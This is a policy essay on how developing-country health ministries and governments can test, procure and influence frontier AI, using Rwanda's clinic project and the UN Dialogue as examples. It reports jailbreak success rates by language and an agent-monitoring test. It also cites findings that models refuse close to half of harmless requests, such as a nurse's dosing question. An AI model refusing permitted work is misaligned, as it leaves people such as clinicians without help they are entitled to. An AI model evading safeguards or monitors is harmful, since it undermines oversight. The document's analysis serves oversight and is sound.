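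Some test results apply across countries. If a model can explain a dangerous laboratory technique to a tester in London, someone in Kigali can probably get the same explanation. A health ministry therefore has little reason to repeat a developer's tests of biological knowledge, which need rare specialists. Its own testing is much more useful for checking whether the safeguards work in local languages and whether the tool is reliable under local conditions, because both can vary by place.

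Translation errors can also weaken biosecurity. Machine translation to or from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has confused smallpox with syphilis, according to a Digital Trends summary of a Rest of World investigation. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so one suspected case would be an international emergency. If a clinic's software recorded that case as syphilis, health officials might not hear about it until other people fell ill.

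### How safeguards vary by language

Several research groups have measured how often models refuse harmful requests in different languages, and *LSR* (2026) found the largest gap. It tested the same requests in English and four West African languages. Models refused about 90% of them in English, but between 35% and 55% in the other languages. A ministry in the region that relied on the English result would expect about 10% of harmful requests to get through, when the real figure could be more than 60%.

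The safety gap between English and other languages also depends on the model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested two models and found that their safeguards were generally easier to bypass in languages other than English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, so a health ministry in Tanzania could gain a lot of safety by choosing the better one. The Japanese and Korean results also suggest that the problem is not limited to poor countries or to languages with few speakers.

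Jailbreaks sometimes succeed more often in English than in low-resource languages. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) got harmful responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku in 52.7% of English attempts, 60.0% of Afrikaans ones and 41.8% of Kiswahili ones. GPT-4o-mini gave harmful responses more often in English (83.6%) than in Afrikaans (78.2%). Both are small models from 2024, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to current systems.

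Newer evidence from *AfriGuard* (2026) suggests that strong models, both closed and open, keep much of their English safety performance in ten African languages. Small open models lose more, and so do "guardrail" models, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A ministry with little money might choose a small open model and add a cheap guardrail. This combination could work well in an English demonstration but badly in a clinic where people speak an African language.

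Models can also be too cautious. *TukaBench* (2026) finds that they often refuse close to half of harmless requests, perhaps because they react to alarming words rather than to the meaning of the sentence. For example, a nurse who asks what dose of a drug would be fatal, to avoid giving it, might get no answer. Models did not clearly refuse harmless requests more often in African languages than in English, but they gave off-topic or incoherent answers more often. A test that counts only refusals would miss these unhelpful answers.

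These studies don't establish how safe a particular clinic tool would be, because they cover harmful requests in general and a developer may have separate filters for biology that work better or worse. They also don't measure safety in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, unless it was among the languages they tested. According to a 2025 study cited by Capital FM, AI models support only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy get consistent coverage. Kinyarwanda is not one of those four, so Rwanda's health ministry should ask for results in Kinyarwanda before it accepts results for "African languages".

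### Cheap tests first

Ireri and colleagues recommend testing in tiers. Evaluators would use free tools and small models for most of the work, send only difficult cases to expensive models or experts, and reserve the most demanding studies for risks that could reach the threshold for critical harm.

Free software covers much of the first tier. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lets researchers run the same set of questions on different models and vary the language or the setting. The *LSR* test already works with Inspect. Control Arena is a similar tool for AI agents. A tester could use it to check whether a monitoring system would notice an agent trying to open patient records without permission.

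Suppose that Rwanda's health ministry writes 1,000 questions that nurses might ask, in each of Kinyarwanda, French and English. At 500 tokens per answer, the 3,000 answers come to 1.5 million tokens and cost about $15 at the price above. A small model marks the answers and flags 200 as possibly dangerous. If clinicians spend five minutes on each flagged answer, the review takes about 17 hours of their time. That time is worth far more than the computing, so it makes sense for clinicians to review only the flagged answers.

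*AfriGuard* found that small models lose the most ability in African languages, so a small model that marks answers in Kinyarwanda may miss the mistakes the ministry is looking for. Clinicians should also check a random sample of the answers that the small model passed. Checking 300 would take another 25 hours. If none are dangerous, the ministry can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% (3/300) of all the passed answers are dangerous.

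The next step depends on how much harm the error could cause. A wrong dose for a rare skin condition needs correction but does not justify a costly study. If the tool tends to mistake an unfamiliar infection for malaria, the same error could occur in hundreds of clinics at once and hide the start of an epidemic. The ministry could then pay for an exercise in which actors describe the symptoms of an invented disease to nurses, some with the tool and some without. Comparing the two groups would show whether the tool speeds up or delays the first report.

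The threshold is a sensible way to decide which expensive tests to buy, but it leaves out harms that develop slowly, including many of the deployment harms Orembo describes. The ministry should therefore fix any serious error it finds in the first tier.

Local tests take time, and Ireri and colleagues warn that very detailed ones may come too late to affect the decision to deploy. The ministry can reduce this problem by reusing its 1,000 questions whenever the developer updates the model. It should not publish all of them, since a developer could then train a model to answer them well without making it safer.

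### What a health ministry could require

The ministry has the most influence before the tools reach the clinics. Rwanda is the first country in the project, and OpenAI and the Gates Foundation both want it to succeed there. Rwanda's national AI policy already suggests guidelines for buying AI, according to Segun and colleagues. Since the foundation deals with governments, the ministry could put its conditions in its agreement with the foundation and ask the foundation to require OpenAI to meet them too.

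| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Testing | The ministry may test the tool in local languages before launch and after every change of model, and may publish the results |
| Incident notice | The developer reports any serious incident involving the same model within 72 hours, wherever it happened |
| Fallback without AI | Clinics keep paper forms and printed treatment guides, and practise working without the tool |
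| Withdrawal of service | The developer gives six months' notice, except in a safety emergency, and hands over records in a usable format |

These terms are suggestions, and there is no sign that Horizon1000 has adopted them. The 72-hour deadline matches the one in European law for reporting personal data breaches to regulators. The notice should go to both the named official and the computer emergency team, because OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare access. It should also cover incidents in other countries, because a fault discovered in Kenya could affect a clinic in Rwanda on the same day.

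Fallback plans for AI systems have to work when nobody is available to step in. Ireri and colleagues argue that depending on human intervention is often unsafe where resources are scarce, and recommend systems that fail safely by themselves. For example, a clinic's system could send a patient to the ordinary queue if the connection is lost, instead of leaving the referral unfinished.

The withdrawal term should let the developer suspend a dangerous model at once. It could also require the developer to keep an earlier, safer version ready, or to remove clinical advice while leaving the paperwork functions running. The World Internet Conference report recommends similar options for grave risks, including reduced functionality and a return to an earlier version. Earlier technology projects in developing countries struggled after their first funding ended, according to *Gates Foundation and OpenAI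 launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026), so the agreement should also state what the service will cost after 2028 and who will pay.

Too many conditions on AI tools could delay ones that save lives. In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), Gates warns that health inequality will grow if Africa gets AI only after richer countries have benefited. Adegoke reports that Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, a quarter of what WHO recommends. Gates therefore has a strong point, since patients who see no health worker may be better off with an imperfect tool.

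But the terms above would cause little delay. Only the testing has to come before launch, and the first tier of tests could take a few weeks. The ministry could also introduce the paperwork functions first and clinical advice later, starting in a few well-staffed clinics. Money need not be an obstacle either. The Gates Foundation has separately pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). Five percent of the full amount would provide $375,000 for testing, far more than the first tier needs.

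Other governments could copy the terms. Capital FM names Kenya as a possible later country for the project, and a developer that has accepted a 72-hour notice period in Rwanda would find it awkward to refuse one in Kenya. Developers might leave out a very small country that made the same demands alone, so neighbours have good reason to agree on common terms.

### Where national oversight ends

A contract covers only the tool the ministry buys. A nurse can still ask a free chatbot on her own phone, and blocking the chatbot would not reliably stop her because of the virtual private networks and foreign servers that Abungu and colleagues mention. The ministry can reduce this use by providing a better tool, but it cannot eliminate it. The ministry also has no way to notice someone using an open-weight model at home to plan a biological attack.

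A lack of skills and money also limits national capacity. In December 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how AI was used in its society. Relevant laws are more common, and Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. A data protection authority could use a data protection law to ask a clinic operator which patient records it sends abroad, and the named official could help the authority understand the answer.

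National oversight works best on organisations that need a local licence, a public budget or access to government data. For example, a health ministry could let an AI agent draft a disease report but require a nurse to send it, and give the agent no password for the national reporting system. These limits reduce the harm from both a misaligned agent and an ordinary mistake, and the ministry does not need to know in advance which it will face.

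## Influence over AI developers and producing states

A health ministry can set the terms on which its clinics use a model, but it has no say in whether the developer trains a more dangerous one, publishes the parameters for anyone to download, or runs agents on the open internet without monitoring them. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States keep strong powers over companies on their own territory, so the US and Chinese governments are best placed to overrule those decisions.

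At a UN meeting in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*. She said the United States also had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. A government elsewhere can therefore put pressure on a developer directly or on the state that can give the developer orders.

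### Who takes part now

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, reported in September 2024 that 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, adds that only the G7 countries belong to all seven. The figure of 118 is widely quoted, and Bogantes attributed it to a 2026 scientific assessment, although the count was two years old by then.

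The count of 118 countries that signed none of the initiatives is a rough measure of exclusion. The initiatives are outside the UN, and most countries could not have joined some of them. The count also does not measure whether signatories influenced the texts. Kenya and Nigeria are not among the 118 because they signed the Bletchley Declaration, but their signatures are little evidence of how much they influenced it.

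The international network of AI safety institutes is smaller and does more technical work. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that the United States promoted the network and that its members test models together. Kenya was the only low- or middle-income country among the ten founding members in November 2024. Orembo points out that the institutes' access to models depends on voluntary arrangements with AI companies, so even members can lose it.

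The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 drew many more governments and ended with a voluntary declaration. Several frontier developers also made voluntary commitments there, including one to improve model testing in more languages. Better testing could help with safeguards that fail in Kiswahili or Tigrinya, but the commitment would not require developers to tell a government such as Malawi's about a security breach.

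### What the UN Dialogue produced

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, is open to every member state. It negotiates no rules, and its main product is a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these is specifically about dangerous capabilities. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, found very little in the participants' statements about a forum that could keep AI from threatening peace or security. It suggests that access to technology is the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

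Most developing countries also asked for access. The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and China jointly requested permanent support for building national capacity, voluntary financing for it, a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN. They supported safe and trustworthy AI in general terms but mentioned neither biological misuse nor loss of control. Before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

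Money for capacity could still help with the two risks. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab in Goa calls the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, in a summary of the week's events by eTrade for all. A grant could pay for the official and the testers that a small country needs. But it would not change what a developer does, and few delegations seem to have asked for such a change. Costa Rica came closest when Bogantes proposed that governments agree on shared terms, comparable risk classifications and incident reports usable across borders before the next session in 2027.

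The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the Dialogue with evidence that can inform governments, but it cannot compel developers to act. Its 40 members, whom the UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates, serve independently of governments and companies, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In their preliminary report, published on 1 July, they warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Orembo adds that the panel found AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, partly because it depends on foreign technology.

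### Votes

Developing countries have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI do not bind companies or states. They can still use that majority to create UN bodies and decide what those bodies work on. For example, they could ask the UN's scientific panel on AI to study how an AI-assisted pandemic would affect countries that make no vaccines. The Group of 77 is poorly suited to making stronger demands, because it issues its statements jointly with China and is unlikely to ask anything of Chinese developers that the Chinese government opposes.

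In December 1997, 122 states signed a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada, Norway, South Africa and others had moved the talks out of a UN forum where a single country could block them. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but legal trade in these mines nearly stopped and many countries destroyed their stocks. Several European states have recently left the treaty.

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the treaty has not visibly reduced any arsenal. Its supporters had no warheads to give up, whereas many of the countries that banned landmines had mines. Frontier AI looks more like the nuclear case, because the countries that could form a voting majority do not have frontier models.

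### Markets and pooled purchasing

A large middle-income country can change a company's conduct by threatening its access to customers. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. Meta first withdrew some AI features from the country. Within two months it had agreed to notify users and let them object, and the authority lifted its order.

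Countries much smaller than Brazil, which has more than 200 million people, could gain more influence over AI developers by agreeing on a shared safety test. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year in one such country, and that country demands a test costing $15 million. The developer would probably leave. If ten such countries accept the same test, the developer can spend $15 million to keep $100 million a year in revenue. Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have pooled their vaccine orders in a similar way since the 1970s, through the Pan American Health Organization.

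In Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah argues that governments have considerable leverage over frontier AI companies, which depend on public contracts, energy, data infrastructure and export permits. He wants access to sensitive markets to depend on independent evaluations, incident reporting and emergency controls. The United States has more of this leverage than a small country such as Malawi, which issues few permits that a frontier developer needs.

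Pooled purchasing works best for securing terms that a developer can easily accept, such as a promise to report incidents. Buyers are much less likely to get a developer to stop training a model. They have no leverage over an open-weight model that people download for free. A boycott would also deprive their own hospitals of useful tools.

### Data centres, minerals and other scarce inputs

A country that hosts a data centre can attach conditions to land, power and permits. But before construction the company can choose another site, and Africa attracted only 3% of global data-centre investment in 2024, according to Bogantes. The host has more bargaining power once the company has spent its money, but breaking the agreement then would deter other investors. A government should therefore write its terms into the first contract, and might ask for incident notices or computing time for local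 testers. It can't expect much say over the models, because the company can move the computing work to another country.

Mineral exports give producing states a less targeted way to influence AI developers. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and prices more than doubled in 2025 after it suspended exports. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so a shortage would hurt makers of cars and phones long before it hurt AI developers. Indonesia's 2020 ban on exporting nickel ore brought in smelters, many of them Chinese-owned, but gave the country no say in what manufacturers do with the nickel.

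Indonesia used a scarce input more effectively in health, where it had viruses that vaccine makers needed and could not easily get elsewhere. In 2007, it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to get. In 2011, WHO's members adopted a framework under which vaccine makers that benefit from shared samples contribute money and commit vaccines or other supplies for a pandemic.

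The closest equivalent in AI may be data in languages, such as Kinyarwanda, that developers want to serve but have little text for. A government could license hospital records or speech recordings, with privacy safeguards, in return for the results of testing models in those languages. Such a deal might get a developer to fix a tool used in clinics, but it would not slow the development of dangerous biological abilities, because they do not depend on data in those languages.

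### Evidence and public pressure

A country with a few good researchers can influence what others test. Kenya, for example, took part in the network's joint test that found weak safeguards in Kiswahili. Developers can use findings like these to fix specific problems, and the scientific panel can use them in its next report, which will inform the 2027 Dialogue.

Evidence gives outsiders less influence over unreleased models, which they can test only if the developer lets them. A developer can also accept a finding and change nothing. A finding is more likely to lead to changes if a procurement office has agreed to use the same test or if journalists report it.

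Public pressure can work quickly after an incident. OpenAI apologised within a week of Australia's announcement about Medicare. A small state could get more attention by complaining jointly with other states or by working through journalists and legislators in the developer's home country, whom the company has more reason to fear. But publicity fades, and a developer can apologise without changing its procedures.

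Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions have required a crisis. If he is right, writing specific demands before one happens is the most important work. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

### Demands that fit the two risks

GCSP's piece suggests that developers report critical incidents within about 72 hours, the deadline in New York's AI law. Its examples of such incidents include stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. Such a law does little for a foreign government unless someone passes the report on, so governments abroad should ask developers to notify them directly of incidents that affect them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have sent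 its email almost four weeks earlier under a 72-hour notice rule, but it would not have noticed the access any sooner.

Notifying governments of biological misuse is more delicate. If a developer finds that someone in Lima is trying to make a pathogen, Peru's government needs to know. But if the suspect works for a state weapons programme, notifying that state would warn the people responsible. The rule would need an exception for such cases, perhaps one under which the developer notifies the countries most at risk instead.

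*Shared test results.* A government needs to know which model the developer tested, in which languages, with which safeguards switched on, and whether the model reached a dangerous threshold. It does not need the test questions and answers, which could help an attacker. According to GCSP's piece, a US executive order from June 2026 requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the US government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. Other governments could ask the US government for a summary of the findings, at least for models that their hospitals already use.

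Results are hard to compare even when companies share them. At the Geneva session, Syed Ahmed of Infosys said that under one international standard "transparency" means being able to explain a model, while under EU law it means providing logs and other evidence. Japan's delegate was more optimistic. His government and its Southeast Asian partners compared the G7's code of conduct for developers with the region's framework for advanced models and found many more similarities than gaps.

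*Access to defensive tools.* An AI model that finds security flaws can help a national computer emergency team repair a hospital network, but it can also help an attacker break into that network, so developers have good reason to vet users. They could reserve places for emergency teams from poorer countries and rely on a regional body to verify them. Where even that is too risky, developers could run the model themselves on software that many ministries use, and share the repairs. The equivalent in biology would be helping public laboratories with diagnostics and vaccine design.

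Space law offers a precedent for compensating countries for cross-border harm. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage the object does on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault. In 1978, a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million three years later, about half of what Canada had claimed.

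This model suits loss of control better than biological misuse. A developer's records can link its agent to a break-in, as OpenAI's did. After a pandemic, it might be impossible to prove that a chatbot's help was necessary to cause it, and the damage could exceed the developer's assets. A shared fund could pay without such proof, but only up to a limit. If developers together earned $100 billion a year and paid 0.5% of it into the fund, five years of payments would cover one loss of $2.5 billion, the invented country's threshold for critical harm. The fund would be more useful for paying emergency costs in the first weeks.

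*Limits on the most dangerous uses.* Civil society groups in Geneva wanted the co-chairs' summary to include a prohibition on AI that enhances biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. A prohibition would need careful wording because so much of this research is dual-use. For this reason, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that banning AI techniques would work, according to Chesterman's review of his book, and he finds that bans have worked better when they target a specific harm. A workable limit might forbid publishing the weights of any model that passes an agreed threshold for help with biological weapons. A limit aimed at loss of control might forbid giving an AI agent open internet access unless somebody monitors the agent and can stop it.

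Prompt notice seems the best first demand. Developers can give it with little effort, it helps governments address both misuse and loss of control, and it provides the evidence they would need to make the other four demands.

### A UN treaty, a smaller compact or a US–China deal

| Route | Advantage for a state outside the leading powers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| UN treaty | It has a voice in writing the rules | Talks could take years, and producing states can refuse to join |
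| Smaller compact | It could get protection sooner | The founders set the terms |
| US–China deal | It would cover most frontier developers | The state has no seat and may never see the full text |

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) contains the most developed treaty proposal. A general convention would set objectives, including a fair share of AI's benefits, and separate protocols would deal with urgent problems. Under the safety protocol, low-risk AI would need no international rules, while higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop those that threaten humanity until adequate safeguards existed. Other bodies would check compliance and settle disputes.

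A treaty gives small states the strongest formal position, and it could combine safety rules with the access and money that the Group of 77 wants. But the politics are discouraging. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was no support for an ambitious institution and no money to fund one. A treaty that the United States and China refused to sign would resemble the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

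Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety protocol first and extend it to everyone later, which makes their plan similar to a compact. GCSP's piece supports a proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, that covers only four extreme risks. The proposal would apply to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that also have abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. This narrow scope may make agreement easier, but it leaves out jobs and most of the deployment harms that Orembo describes.

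Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, also said that countries acting together can shape AI governance before all 193 members agree. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports that her main concern was child safety. Her reasoning also applies to incident notice. Governments outside the founding group should insist that any country can join later on the same terms, and that members warn non-members whose people are in danger. Without the second condition, a compact could exclude the states least able to detect an attack.

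A deal between the United States and China could change developers' conduct fastest. According to GCSP, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". If a deal kept such models from terrorists, other countries would benefit without having to negotiate. But the two governments could define the danger so broadly that legitimate laboratories elsewhere lost access, and they have little reason to include compensation for anyone else.

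Outsiders can sometimes change a deal between great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but they needed other countries to sign it. Mexico and other non-nuclear states obtained stronger language on peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament, though the promise turned out to be weak. Outsiders would have less leverage over an AI deal that needed only two signatures, but more if it relied on them to inspect data centres or control the resale of chips.

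For most low- and middle-income countries, the best first aim is probably a small compact that includes at least one producing state and is open to new members. In the meantime, they can use the UN to build support for the compact and raise money for capacity. Without a producing state, members of a compact could still coordinate purchasing and share warnings, but they could not control what developers train.

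### Telling influence from attendance

Counts of who attended the Geneva meeting vary. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, while Donmez quotes one of the co-chairs as saying 170. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the co-chairs spoke of more than 100. Even an exact count would not show which participants had any influence.

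That same week, someone asked Baerbock how the UN could give the Global South real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that agreement among all the UN's members was almost impossible (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, then helped unveil the UN's new AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. The commission may give Kagame useful contacts, but its job is to expand access and build trust, and it has no regulatory powers.

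A government can judge its influence by writing down a demand before a meeting, including who has to act and by when, and checking afterwards whether they did. It also has to consider whether they would have acted anyway. Brazil's influence on Meta is fairly easy to see because the company agreed to new terms after the authority's order. When a summit declaration includes a phrase that every delegation wanted, no country can claim much credit for it.

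| Attendance | Influence |
|---|---|
| A delegate calls for incident reporting | A developer starts sending notices to foreign governments |
| A national institute joins a joint test | A developer fixes a model or delays its release because of the results |
| A summary supports capacity-building | A regulator receives money and hires testers |
| A small state co-chairs a session | The session adopts a proposal that small states wrote |

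The Group of 77 has proposed judging the Dialogue's success by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. This is a fair test of development policy, but a country could gain access to all five and still not learn of a dangerous incident until months later.

The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. If governments have by then agreed on a common incident report, as Costa Rica proposed, and at least one frontier developer uses it, Costa Rica will have had some influence. If the next summary only repeats that such reports would be useful, a foreign ministry that can spare two diplomats might do better to have one of them negotiate a joint purchasing agreement with its neighbours.
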